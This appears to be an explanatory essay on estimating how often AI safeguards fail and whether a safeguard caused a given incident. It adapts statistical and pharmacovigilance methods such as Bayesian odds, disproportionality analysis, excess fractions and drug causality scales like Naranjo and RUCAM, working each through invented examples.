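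The severity that matters is that of the harms the safeguard was meant to prevent. A miss that happened to lead to a death is no stronger evidence of a poor filter than an identical miss that the customer ignored.

### How much one miss proves

A miss is evidence against a safeguard to the extent that it was more likely to happen if the safeguard is poor than if it is good. Bayes's rule, which some methods of assessing drug reactions also use, expresses this in terms of odds:

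odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the safeguard is poor, divided by its probability if the safeguard is good.

Suppose a supplier promises that its filter misses only 1 in 1,000 dangerous attempts, and an investigator wants to know whether the true miss rate is 2%. She starts with odds of 1 to 99 that it is, a probability of 1%. She then picks one dangerous attempt at random from the logs and finds that the filter missed it. The probability of this was 0.02 if the true rate is 2% and 0.001 if the filter is as good as promised, so the likelihood ratio is 20. The odds become 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%, so the filter is still probably as good as promised. A miss on a second random dangerous attempt would raise the odds to 400 to 99, a probability of about 80%.

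Incidents rarely reach investigators by random sampling. Suppose the filter has handled 20,000 dangerous attempts, and the investigator heard about this one only because the filter missed it. Her evidence is then only that at least one of the 20,000 attempts got through. At the promised miss rate of 0.1%, the probability of this is 1 − 0.999^20,000, which is within about two billionths of 1. At a miss rate of 2%, it is even closer to 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore practically 1, so the probability that the filter is poor stays at 1%.

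Smaller numbers of attempts give results in between:

| Attempts among which a miss would have come to light | Chance of at least one miss at 1 in 1,000 | Chance of at least one miss at 2% | Likelihood ratio | Resulting probability that the rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2% | 20 | 17% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 87% | 9.1 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Nearly 100% | 1.6 | 1.6% |
| 20,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 1.0 | 1.0% |

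How a case was discovered matters much less if the investigation finds a lasting defect. An investigator who learns that the filter ignores Polish can confirm it with a few test messages, and the gap exists whether she found it through a random check or a newspaper story.

If failures occur by chance, she can recover much of the lost information by counting all the misses. At the promised rate, 20,000 attempts should produce about 20. Suppose she finds 35. A filter with the promised rate would produce 35 or more only about 0.15% of the time, so the promise looks doubtful. But a rate of 2% would have produced about 400, so the count practically rules that out. A rate of 2 in 1,000, which predicts 40 misses, fits much better. A count of 35 is about 71 times as likely at that rate as at the promised one, and this likelihood ratio would turn prior odds of 1 to 99 into 71 to 99, a probability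 of about 42%.

This calculation assumes that the misses are independent and the count is complete. If one person caused 16 of the 35 known misses with variants of a single trick, there were only 20 separate failures, the number the supplier's promise implies. If people notice only one miss in ten, the total is probably about 350, which is much closer to the 400 expected at a 2% rate.

### Reports without denominators

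A safeguard's miss rate is the number of failures divided by the number of attempts. Incident reports supply only the number of failures. The number of attempts, if it was recorded at all, is usually in the company's own logs.

Incident counts alone are easy to misread. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) links OpenAI to more incidents than any company except Alphabet in its sample of firms registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. But OpenAI's products have far more users and receive more press coverage than those of smaller companies, so the higher count does not show that its safeguards are worse.

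Shares of reports can mislead in the same way. Among the Agent Incident Registry's records of agents built on generative AI, 54% of those on fully autonomous systems involved actual harm, compared with 8% of those on assistants. Kumar and colleagues warn against concluding that autonomy is dangerous, because the two groups of records came from different kinds of sources. Across the registry, only 5 of the 285 records from researchers' demonstrations or responsible disclosure of flaws involved actual harm, compared with 179 of the 202 records of real-world attacks and unprovoked failures. Fully autonomous systems had many more records of such attacks and failures than some other groups, which would raise the share of their records that involved harm even if they were no riskier.

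*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a raw count of incidents combines how often harm occurs per use, how much people use the systems, and how likely anyone is to report the harm. Self-driving cars are a rare case in which the rate of harm per use can be separated from the other two, because California requires companies that test them to report collisions and has records of the miles driven. For deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings, the best measure of use Abraham and colleagues could construct came from the number of people who had bookmarked eight popular deepfake programs on the software site GitHub. Bookmarks measure programmers' interest and are only loosely related to the number of fakes.

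The numerators also have errors. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that the OECD's monitor processes news in four-day windows, so an incident that stays in the news for months can appear as several entries. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* notes that slow-building harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, may never appear because no single event prompts a report.

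Some broad conclusions may hold despite these problems. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on insurance for AI, compared an index of incidents with an index of usage and found that usage was growing substantially faster. The finding held when the report varied its calculations, but it relies on three annual figures and on an incident index that combines actual harms with lawsuits and thwarted attempts at misuse. Even a reliable trend would not show the miss rate of any one safeguard.

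### Disproportionality analysis

Drug safety analysts have worked with missing denominators for decades. A national database may contain thousands of reports about a drug but no record of how many people took it. Disproportionality analysis uses other reports in place of the denominator. It tests whether a particular illness makes up a larger share of the reports about one drug than of the reports about all other drugs.

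The calculation starts by sorting the reports into four groups:

| | Illness of interest | Other illnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Drug of interest | a | b |
| All other drugs | c | d |

The proportional reporting ratio is [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)]. Suppose a database has 400 reports about a drug, including 20 of liver injury, and 100,000 reports about other drugs, including 1,000 of liver injury. Liver injury accounts for 5% of the drug's reports and 1% of the others, so the ratio is 5. A similar measure, the reporting odds ratio, is ad/bc, or 5.2 in this example. In *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024) give a common rule for treating a result as a signal. It requires a proportional reporting ratio of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-square statistic of at least 4, which makes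 chance an unlikely explanation. The drug in the example easily meets all three criteria.

A signal is a reason to read the individual reports closely. It is not an estimate of risk, because the ratio depends on what else people report about the drug. A second drug could have the same number of users and the same 20 reports of liver injury, but 1,980 reports of other problems instead of 380. Liver injury would then make up 1% of its reports, the same share as for other drugs, so no signal would appear even though the second drug is just as dangerous to the liver.

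Reporting habits also distort the ratio. After a regulator's warning or a wave of press coverage, doctors report the publicised reaction more often, whether or not it has become more common. Patients who take a diabetes drug may develop inflammation of the pancreas because of their diabetes rather than the drug. Duplicate reports can inflate a ratio, and reports are often incomplete. In *Disproportionality analysis of adverse event reporting with aspirin, statins, and their co-exposure*, which used the American database, 42% of reports lacked the patient's age. Cutroneo and colleagues advise against using the method to compare the safety of two drugs, and criticise the many published studies that present signals as proof of causation. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* found that nobody had verified the vast majority of the signals it examined.

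For AI safeguards, the equivalent analysis would test whether, say, household chemicals make up an unusually large share of the reports about one filter. This could help an investigator find a gap in coverage, but it could not identify a filter that is equally bad at everything, since no single type of harm would stand out among its reports. It would also require a database that records which filter was in place, which public databases rarely do.

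### Proposals to pool AI reports

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 call for collecting reports about AI systems to reveal patterns. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended an adverse event reporting system and cited the systems for vaccines, aircraft and vehicle defects as models.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the public should be able to report problems with a specific AI system to an administrator, who would combine the reports and act when a pattern emerged. Its main example is VAERS, the American database of suspected vaccine reactions, whose staff look for reactions reported more often than a baseline would predict. After the COVID-19 vaccination campaign began, researchers who analysed VAERS reports found that the extra risk of heart inflammation was concentrated in younger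 men, which individual doctors' case reports had not revealed. Dai and colleagues contrast VAERS with a database of complaints about American banks and lenders, which forwards each complaint to the company concerned. They know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from patterns in those complaints.

Whether such a system can solve the problem of denominators depends partly on who runs it. A developer has the usage records but may choose to ignore the results. An outside organisation has little information beyond the reports, and would have to make assumptions about how many people used the chatbot and what share of those harmed reported it. Other industries have sometimes estimated the share of incidents that are reported. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the American aviation regulator's reporting systems. An analyst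 could use that figure to correct the count of collisions with some confidence, but nobody has a comparable figure for chatbots.

Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, propose that hospitals pool errors from different tasks that rely on the same ability of a model. In their hypothetical example, a hospital uses AI to summarise patients' stays, write notes during appointments and draft discharge instructions. Staff notice missing information in each task, but too rarely to cause concern. When the hospital pools the errors, it finds that they occur when the input is too long, and it can fix all three tasks together. Kellogg and colleagues include safeguards among the abilities they would monitor this way. A supplier whose filter protects 500 shops could similarly pool errors to detect a weakness that no single shop would see, and it could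 count the conversations as well as the errors.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that no one can calculate precise risks from current reporting. They suggest that panels of experts instead assign each type of incident to one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion and unmitigated" or "rare and mitigated". A phase may be enough for a government deciding whether to require audits, but it is too coarse to establish whether a particular filter misses 1 attempt in 1,000 or 2 in 1,000.

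### The excess fraction

A company with reliable denominators can compare the rate of incidents before and after it repairs a safeguard. The excess fraction is

(rate before − rate after) / rate before.

Suppose a company that sells an AI agent to accountancy firms repairs a faulty limit on sending emails, and thefts of client files fall from 12 to 3 per million tasks. The excess fraction is (12 − 3)/12, or 75%.

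Under two conditions, given in *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013), the 75% figure is also the chance that a working limit would have prevented any given theft before the repair. Statisticians call that chance the probability of causation or the probability of necessity, and it is a probabilistic form of the but-for test.

One condition is that there is no confounding, which here means that nothing except the repair changed the rate. If police arrested a gang responsible for half the thefts in the month of the repair, the rate would have fallen to 6 without any repair, so the repair reduced it only from 6 to 3, or by 50%. A similar error arises when a company makes repairs in response to an unusually bad month, since the rate would probably have fallen anyway.

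Confounding can also hide a cause, as Tian and Pearl illustrate with an invented lawsuit over a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients given the drug die, compared with 14 of every 1,000 not given it, so the excess fraction is only 12.5%. Outside the trial, half of all patients choose to take the drug, and 2 of every 1,000 who take it die, compared with 28 of every 1,000 who do not. Based on the trial, 28 of every 2,000 patients would die if nobody took the drug. Outside the trial, 1,000 of those 2,000 decline it, and their 28 deaths already account for the whole total. None of the patients who chose the drug would therefore have died without it, and the probability that it caused a death among them is 100%. The trial's figure is misleading for these patients because the trial included terminally ill people, who avoid the drug when they have a choice.

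The other condition, monotonicity, requires that the repair cause no new incidents. Suppose the working limit prevents 10 of the 12 thefts, but also leads some employees to share files through an unprotected website, where thieves steal one set. The rate after the repair is again 3 and the excess fraction 75%, but the chance that the limit would have prevented a given earlier theft is 10/12, or 83%. If the repair prevented all 12 thefts and caused 3 new ones, that chance would be 100%, with the same excess fraction. Without monotonicity, the excess fraction therefore gives only a minimum for the chance that the repair would have prevented a given theft.

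The minimum can be very uninformative if a safeguard helps some users and harms others. Zhang, Wang and Miao (2025), in *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution*, give an example with two equally large groups. A treatment raises the risk of a bad outcome from 10% to 40% in one group and lowers it from 80% to 10% in the other. At least 60% of the bad outcomes among treated people would not have occurred without the treatment. But the overall risk falls from 45% to 25%, so the excess fraction is negative, which wrongly suggests that the treatment caused none of them.

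Even when both conditions hold, the 75% applies to an incident picked at random from those before the repair. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* makes the same point about patients. For example, a working email limit might have been certain to stop 9 of 12 thefts, while in the other 3 the files left by another route. In that case, once investigators learn from the logs which route the files took in a particular theft, the chance that the limit would have stopped it is either 100% or 0%.

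Some American courts have used the population figure to decide individual cases. Zhang and colleagues cite 2004 litigation over silicone breast implants in which a federal court required evidence that the implants had at least doubled the risk of disease. A doubled risk gives an excess fraction of 50%, which corresponds to the legal standard of "more probable than not". If there is no confounding, this rule is harder on injured people than the standard requires, because the probability that the implants caused the disease can exceed 50% even when the risk has less than doubled.

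*Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) gives a further reason why the excess fraction can be too low. Suppose 24 people develop leukaemia within 20 years of exposure to radiation, and only 18 would have done so without it. The excess fraction is 6/24, or 25%. The radiation may have caused six additional cases and had no effect on the rest. Or it may have brought every case forward by five years, so that six people who would have fallen ill after the 20 years fell ill within them. In that case, it contributed to all 24 illnesses. The totals are the same either way, so we cannot tell from the data which happened.

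As Greenland and Robins note, the same difficulty arises with any preventive measure, so it applies to safeguards too. If thieves stopped by the email limit usually find another way in within a month, repairing the limit will prevent most thefts over a week but few over a year. The excess fraction measured over a year could be close to zero even if every stolen file got out through the faulty limit.

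## How drug safety scales rate the cause of a single case

A causality scale is a set of rules for combining the details of a particular case into a rating. Unlike the excess fraction, it takes account of details such as when the illness began, what happened after the patient stopped the drug and what else could explain the symptoms.

Fred Karch and Louis Lasagna published an early set of rules in 1977, and Michael Kramer and colleagues published another in 1979. *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions* (Naranjo, Busto and colleagues, 1981) reports that few doctors used either in routine practice, perhaps because both were too detailed and slow. It introduces a scale with only ten questions. *Tools for Etiologic Diagnosis of Drug-Induced Allergic Conditions* describes this scale and those most common in French- and Spanish-speaking countries as modifications of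 Karch and Lasagna's method.

Many other scales followed, but they rely on much the same evidence. *Imputation of adverse drug reactions* found 29 scales and compared ten of them. All ten combined five criteria: timing, dechallenge, rechallenge, alternative causes and earlier reports of the same reaction. Some scales, including Naranjo's, also use the dose and objective confirmation.

### The shared criteria

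A drug cannot cause an illness that began before the patient took it. The interval between taking the drug and falling ill also matters, because drugs tend to cause a given reaction within a typical period, while an unrelated illness could begin at any time. Hammad, Afsar and colleagues (2023) note in *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* that a drug that leaves the body quickly is not a plausible cause of an event several weeks later. A cancer, however, may take long exposure to develop. Occasionally the timing is almost conclusive by itself. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs to which deaths have been attributed* gives the example of a patient who died within minutes of an injection of technetium fanolesomab, a radioactive substance used in medical scans.

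Dechallenge means stopping the drug to see whether the reaction subsides. If the drug is sustaining the illness, the patient should improve without it. But many illnesses improve anyway, and some come and go. Doctors often start a treatment on the day they stop the drug, so they can't tell whether the treatment or stopping the drug helped. A lack of improvement doesn't rule out the drug either, since a drug can do permanent damage.

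Rechallenge means giving the drug again to see whether the reaction returns. It is much stronger evidence than dechallenge because an unrelated illness would have to match the drug's timing twice by coincidence. If an unrelated rash had a 1 in 10 chance of clearing up in the week the patient stopped the drug, and then a 1 in 10 chance of returning in the week the patient restarted it, the chance of both would be 1 in 100. Doctors seldom repeat a drug deliberately after a serious reaction because it could hurt the patient again, but it sometimes happens by accident, such as when another doctor prescribes the drug without knowing about the first reaction.

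An alternative cause is anything else that could explain the illness by itself, such as a viral infection in a patient with liver injury. Ruling out alternatives makes the drug a more likely cause. According to LiverTox, a US National Institutes of Health reference on drugs and liver injury, a factor that only makes a patient more susceptible does not count as an alternative. A step in the process by which the drug does harm does not count either. In an example from Hammad and colleagues, a patient takes a drug known to raise blood pressure and then has a heart attack. The high blood pressure may be how the drug caused the heart attack, so an assessor should not treat it as an alternative cause.

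Earlier reports matter because a drug that has caused an illness before is a more plausible cause of the next case. This criterion makes new reactions harder to discover, because the first patients to suffer one will score lower than later patients with identical symptoms.

If a reaction gets worse at a higher dose and better at a lower one, the drug is probably involved. A toxic level of the drug in the blood is also evidence of its involvement. The lack of such a pattern is only weak evidence against the drug, because some reactions, including many allergies, can occur at any dose.

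Objective confirmation, such as a laboratory result or a nurse's record of a rash, shows that the event happened, but not that the drug caused it. Tests that reveal how the drug did the damage are more informative but rare.

### Evidence about populations

These criteria resemble the nine considerations that the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill proposed in 1965 for deciding whether an exposure causes a disease. *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment* (Gallagher, Kirkham and colleagues, 2011) lists them as strength, consistency, specificity, timing, dose response, biological plausibility, coherence, experimental evidence and analogy. The designers of later scales borrowed from them, although Bradford Hill did not write them for drug reactions.

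The main difference is that Bradford Hill was concerned with populations. The strength of an association is how much more common a disease is among exposed people than among others, and its consistency is whether different studies find it. A single case provides no evidence of either. Dechallenge and rechallenge, by contrast, are small experiments on one person. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden works with the World Health Organization (WHO) on drug safety. According to its *Clinical assessment* (2024), its staff apply Bradford Hill's criteria to series of reports about the same reaction and a separate system, WHO-UMC, to single reports.

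### The Naranjo scale

We can compare the main methods using an invented patient. A 60-year-old woman takes tablets for a fungal nail infection. On day 40 her skin turns yellow, and a blood test shows that her level of ALT, an enzyme released by damaged liver cells, is 20 times the normal limit. She stops taking the tablets, and 20 days later her ALT has fallen to 7.5 times the limit. Her doctors find no viral hepatitis, blocked bile duct or other liver disease. She doesn't drink and takes no other drugs. The tablets' leaflet lists liver injury as a side effect.

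To use the Naranjo scale, an assessor answers ten questions and adds up the points:

| Question | Yes | No | Unknown | This patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Have conclusive reports already linked the drug to this reaction? | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 2. Did the event begin after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| 3. Did the patient improve after stopping the drug or taking a specific antidote? | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
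| 4. Did the reaction return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Could something else have caused the event by itself? | −1 | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| 6. Did the reaction return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Did tests find a toxic level of the drug in the blood or other fluids? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8. Did the reaction worsen at a higher dose or ease at a lower one? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
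| 9. Has the patient reacted similarly to this or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10. Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Total | | | | 7 |

Totals range from −4 to 13. A total of 0 or less means the drug is a "doubtful" cause, 1 to 4 "possible", 5 to 8 "probable" and 9 or more "definite".

The woman gets 1 point because the leaflet lists liver injury, 2 because her illness began after she started the tablets, and 1 because she improved after stopping them. Question 4 adds nothing because nobody gave her the tablets again. A thorough search found no other cause, so the answer to question 5 is "no", which is worth 2 points. Questions 6 to 9 add nothing because her doctors gave her no placebo, did not measure the drug in her blood and never changed the dose, and she had not taken a similar drug before. The blood tests confirm the injury, which adds 1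 point. Her total is 7, so the scale rates the tablets as a probable cause.

LiverTox's instructions also allow a "yes" to question 4 when the link between drug and reaction is well known and a second exposure would be unethical. An assessor who applied that exception would add 2 points and reach 9, which is "definite". The score would then include points for a rechallenge that never took place, and it would count the known link twice, since question 1 already gives a point for it. Readers could not see either problem from the total alone.

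The fixed points cause a more serious problem when one fact should decide the rating. Suppose the woman's skin had turned yellow the day before her first tablet. The tablets could not have caused that, but her score on question 2 would only drop from +2 to −1. Her total would be 4, and the scale would still rate the tablets a "possible" cause. Hammad and colleagues report a related criticism, that scoring systems assume the effects of separate pieces of evidence simply add up, which may not be true in every case. Gallagher and colleagues add that nobody has justified the points or the boundaries between the bands.

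If a patient takes several drugs, the assessor scores each separately, and the one with the highest score is the most likely cause. If the assessor suspects an interaction, they answer the questions for the interacting drugs together. Naranjo and colleagues also adapted the questions to illnesses caused by stopping a drug. In these cases, restarting the drug counts as the dechallenge, and stopping it again counts as the rechallenge.

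### The WHO-UMC categories

The WHO-UMC system has no points. The assessor reads the whole case and chooses the category whose description fits best. Zaki (2011), in *Adverse drug reaction and causality assessment scales*, gives the criteria, of which these are the main ones:

| Category | Timing | Disease or other drugs | Effect of stopping the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible | Cannot explain the event | Plausible |
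| Probable | Reasonable | Unlikely to explain the event | Clinically reasonable |
| Possible | Reasonable | Could also explain the event | Unknown or unclear |
| Unlikely | Makes a link improbable | Provide a plausible explanation | Not part of the criteria |

Whether a case is rated "possible" or "probable" depends mostly on alternative causes. If another cause explains the event as well as the drug does, the rating can't be higher than "possible", however well the timing fits. "Probable" also requires a reasonable response to stopping the drug, but it doesn't require rechallenge.

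"Certain" has two further requirements. The event must be a specific, objective disorder or a recognised effect of the drug, and rechallenge must be satisfactory "if necessary". The case of the woman with the liver injury does not meet them, because liver injury has many causes and nobody gave her the drug again. The tablets are therefore a probable cause, as they were on the Naranjo scale.

Two more categories cover cases that an assessor cannot rate. "Conditional" means more data are needed or already under examination. "Unassessable" means the information is insufficient or contradictory and nobody can supplement or verify it.

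The descriptions contain words such as "reasonable" and "plausible", which assessors must interpret. Mouton, Mehta and colleagues (2017), in *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*, note that the system's guidelines are deliberately not explicit. An expert can therefore decide a case on a single fact. For example, an assessor who learned that the woman's illness began before her first tablet would reject the tablets as a cause. However, another person can't easily see how the assessor weighed the evidence.

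### The Liverpool flowchart

Gallagher and colleagues designed the Liverpool tool after they had trouble using the Naranjo scale on children in hospital. Some of the children had repeated episodes of fever and low white blood cell counts during chemotherapy. All the investigators thought the chemotherapy was definitely the cause, but the cases did not reach the 9 points needed for a "definite" rating. Several of Naranjo's questions did not suit these patients, and every "unknown" answer scored zero.

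The Liverpool tool uses a flowchart instead of points. The assessor first considers whether the event followed the drug and whether the patient improved after stopping it. If the patient could not stop the drug, or took it only once, as with a vaccine, the assessor chooses "unassessable" and follows the same path as for "yes". Permanent damage does not automatically rule out the drug.

The assessor then judges how likely it is that an underlying disease caused the event. If this is unlikely, the rating is "definite" when the patient had a positive rechallenge or an earlier episode of the same reaction to the same drug. The children on repeated chemotherapy could reach the top category through such earlier episodes. If the patient had neither, the rating is "probable" when others have already reported the reaction. If the disease is a likely cause, or the assessor is unsure, the rating is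 only "possible" unless there is objective evidence of how the drug caused the reaction. A test that only confirms the reaction does not count as such evidence.

The woman's liver injury again rates as "probable". Another disease is unlikely to have caused it, and liver injury is a known effect of the tablets, but she has never had the reaction before.

Seven investigators rated the same 40 children's cases with both tools, which made 280 ratings per tool. They chose "definite" 8 times with the Naranjo scale and 125 times with the Liverpool tool. Gallagher and colleagues attribute the Liverpool tool's high number to the many children who had had repeated courses of chemotherapy. The number also depends on how the designers drew the tool's flowchart. With an early version, 119 of 140 ratings of another 20 cases were "definite". The team considered this too many and changed the paths until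 the results seemed appropriate to them. The tool therefore partly reflects its designers' opinions about when "definite" is justified.

A flowchart has no weights to set, but it may not always show an assessor how to proceed. Mouton and colleagues' assessors were unsure how to continue if the patient had died, if a second drug might have been responsible, if laboratory results were missing or if doctors could have stopped the drug but hadn't. The chart also led all four assessors to "probable" in cases they thought were "definite".

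### RUCAM, a scale for one organ

General scales have to suit every kind of reaction, from rashes to heart attacks. The Roussel Uclaf Causality Assessment Method, or RUCAM, is only for liver injury, so its criteria can be more exact. It dates from 1993 and takes its name from a French drug company. According to LiverTox's *Roussel Uclaf Causality Assessment Method (RUCAM) in Drug Induced Liver Injury* (2019), an assessor first uses two enzymes to determine whether the injury mainly affects the liver cells or the flow of bile, because the two types develop at different speeds. The woman's very high ALT points to her liver cells. The assessor then awards points in seven categories:

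| Category | Possible points | This patient |
|---|---|---|
| Time from starting or stopping the drug to the injury | +1 or +2 | +2 |
| Course after stopping the drug | −2 to +3 | +2 |
| Risk factors, such as alcohol use or an age of 55 or more | 0 to +2 | +1 |
| Other drugs | −3 to 0 | 0 |
| Causes other than drugs | −3 to +2 | +2 |
| Earlier information about the drug | 0 to +2 | +2 |
| Rechallenge | −2 to +3 | 0 |
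| Total | −9 to +14 | 9 |

The Naranjo scale gives a point for any improvement after the patient stops the drug, but RUCAM is more precise. For injuries to the liver cells, it gives 3 points if the amount of ALT above the normal limit falls by at least half within 8 days, or 2 points if it does so within 30 days. The woman's excess fell from 19 times the limit to 6.5 times, or by 66%, in 20 days, so she gets 2 points. If an injury began before the first dose, the assessor must classify it as unrelated and does not score it.

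Scores above 8 mean "highly probable", 6 to 8 "probable", 3 to 5 "possible" and 1 or 2 "unlikely". A score of 0 or less excludes the drug. The woman's 9 points give a rating of "highly probable", but only because of her age. A 54-year-old with the same illness would have 8 points and a rating of "probable". Whether age belongs in the score is debatable, since a factor that makes a liver more vulnerable does not necessarily make this drug a more likely cause than a virus. *A revised electronic version of RUCAM* dropped the risk factors because they added nothing useful.

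Without rechallenge, a patient whose injury affects the flow of bile and who has no risk factors can score at most 8, which is below the top band, even if the rest of the evidence is perfect. For some types of case, "probable" may therefore be the strongest verdict a scale allows.

### The Bayesian method

Kramer and Naranjo, who had each developed a scored scale, later worked on a method without fixed points. Lane, Hutchinson and colleagues (1986), in *A Bayesian Approach to Causality Assessment*, start with the odds that the drug is the cause before looking at the patient's details. They then multiply these by a likelihood ratio for each group of findings, as Bayes's rule requires:

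odds that the drug was the cause = prior odds × LR(history) × LR(timing) × LR(characteristics) × LR(dechallenge) × LR(rechallenge)

Each likelihood ratio (LR) compares the drug with all other possible causes. Lane and colleagues use a but-for test, under which the drug caused the event if the event would not have happened "as and when it did" without the drug. An illness that required both the drug and the patient's underlying disease therefore counts as caused by the drug.

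The prior odds come from incidence rates. If the tablets, like the drug in the earlier example, triple the rate of liver injury over a year, they account for two of every three injuries among their users, so the prior odds are 2 to 1.

The next step is to estimate how well each finding fits the tablets and the alternatives. Nothing in the woman's history favours either, and she had no rechallenge, so both of those ratios are 1. The others might be:

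| Finding | Probability if the tablets were the cause | Probability if something else was | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The injury began in the second month of the year | 25% | 8.3% | 3 |
| Tests for other causes were negative | 90% | 30% | 3 |
| The enzyme fell by more than half in 20 days | 80% | 40% | 2 |

The 8.3% is one month in twelve, because an unrelated injury could begin at any time in the year after she started the tablets. The other percentages are invented. The odds become 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 36 to 1, or a probability of about 97%.

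A likelihood ratio can be as large or as small as the evidence justifies, unlike a fixed number of points. If the injury began before the first tablet, the ratio for timing is zero and so are the final odds. The assessor must also consider how well each finding fits the alternative causes. Improvement after stopping a drug is weak evidence that the drug caused the injury if patients with a viral infection would have recovered just as fast, but the Naranjo scale gives it 1 point either way.

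Lane and colleagues argue that assessors can estimate these percentages even when data are missing, because a probability expresses how strongly an assessor believes something and doesn't have to be an observed frequency. The assessor can often base the estimate on similar cases. For example, if they knew of no relevant difference between a new penicillin-type antibiotic and related drugs, they would estimate a 10% risk of diarrhoea, because the reported rates for the related drugs range from about 5% to 25% and are most often around 10%.

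They also recommend trying a range of values. If the woman's doctor thought the tests might be negative in 60%, rather than 30%, of injuries with other causes, the ratio for that finding would be 1.5 and the final odds would be 18 to 1, a probability of 95%. That is so close to 97% that it would hardly be worth searching for a better estimate.

Breaking the judgement into parts also lets researchers check some of the estimates behind it. For example, they can find out how many liver injuries begin in the second month of treatment and correct an assessor's estimate. They can't check the final probability directly, because nobody will ever know for certain whether the tablets injured this woman.

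The method's main drawback is the work it takes. Lane and colleagues admit that it is difficult to use and not yet standardised. A full analysis of a single case can take weeks, whereas an expert may reach an overall judgement in minutes. The calculation can also go wrong if two findings overlap. For example, a doctor who counted two tests for the same virus as independent evidence would overstate the case against the drug. To avoid this, the assessor has to estimate each ratio given the findings already included.

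### What each method requires

Hammad and colleagues divide the methods into three families: expert judgement, algorithms and probability models. WHO-UMC relies on expert judgement. It can use any information in the case, but the assessor needs enough experience to recognise a plausible reaction. The Naranjo scale, the Liverpool tool and RUCAM are algorithms. They require answers to particular questions, but another person can check how the assessor reached the result. The Bayesian method is a probability model, and it requires background rates and numerical estimates as well as the facts of the case.

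The families also differ in how they treat missing information. Suppose the woman's doctors never tested for viral hepatitis or any other cause of liver injury:

| Method | Other causes ruled out | No tests for other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Naranjo | 7, probable | 5, probable |
| WHO-UMC | Probable | Possible, or conditional if tests can still be done |
| Liverpool | Probable | Possible |
| RUCAM | 9, highly probable | 5, possible |
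| Bayesian | 97% | 92% |

On the Naranjo scale, the missing tests lower the woman's score by 2 points, but the tablets are still rated a "probable" cause, even though nobody looked for the most common alternatives. RUCAM is much stricter. It subtracts 2 points if doctors have ruled out fewer than four of six common causes, so her score for that category falls from +2 to −2. This gives doctors a reason to investigate properly, but it also counts a lack of information as evidence that the drug was not the cause.

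In the Bayesian method, a missing test has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it does not change the odds. Infections and other diseases still count as possible causes because the prior odds include them. But a ratio of 1 is correct only if the reason the test is missing is unrelated to the cause. If doctors tend to skip tests when they are already convinced that a drug is to blame, a missing test is itself evidence about the cause.

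Hammad and colleagues advise that missing information should not always count for or against a drug. The Naranjo scale gives every unknown answer 0 points, which appears to follow this advice, but on six of its ten questions "no" also scores 0. A patient who fails to improve after stopping the drug gets the same score on that question as one who never stopped it, so the total leaves out some of the evidence against the drug.

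### Why incomplete cases become "possible"

Unknown answers lower the Naranjo scores of strong cases. In ordinary practice, doctors seldom give a placebo, and they may have no reason to measure the drug in the blood or change the dose. Many patients have never taken the drug before. If questions 6 to 9 all score 0, the highest possible total is 9, and a case needs full marks on every other question to be rated "definite". The maximum falls to 7 if the patient is also not given the drug again (rechallenge).

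Unknown answers can also raise the score of a weak case, because evidence against the drug goes uncounted. Suppose a man develops a rash after taking a drug that nobody has linked to rashes. He has also touched poison ivy, which could explain the rash, and the rash does not return when he takes the drug again. The case gets 2 points for timing and loses 1 for the poison ivy and 1 for the rechallenge, for a total of 0, or "doubtful". If the report leaves out the poison ivy and the rechallenge, the total is 2, or "possible".

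If the report on the woman with the liver injury left out the search for other causes and her recovery, her total would instead fall from 7 to 4, which is also "possible". A strong case and a weak one would then have the same rating because both reports were incomplete.

The reports that regulators receive often lack information the Naranjo scale needs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) processed more than two million reports in 2025. Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, had four assessors apply the scale to 723 reports from the FDA's database. The assessors gave 0 points for timing in 99% of the reports because the treatment dates were missing. They gave 0 for blood levels, dose and earlier reactions in every report. A report with 0 on all four questions can score at most 8, and a rating of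 "definite" requires at least 9. The average total was 2.51, and most ratings were "possible".

The same study tested a language model, GPT-5.2, on these reports. It often gave 2 points for timing where the human assessors gave 0, because it inferred from the context that the event had followed the drug. Those points rest on an assumption about why people file reports rather than on a recorded date, though the inference may well be correct, since people usually report an event because it happened after they took something.

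An assessor can show how much missing answers matter by giving the range of possible totals. For example, a report that says only that a known reaction began after the patient took the drug scores 3, or "possible". The answers to the other eight questions could bring the total to anywhere from 0 to 13, which covers all four bands from "doubtful" to "definite".

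## Applying the drug criteria to AI safeguards

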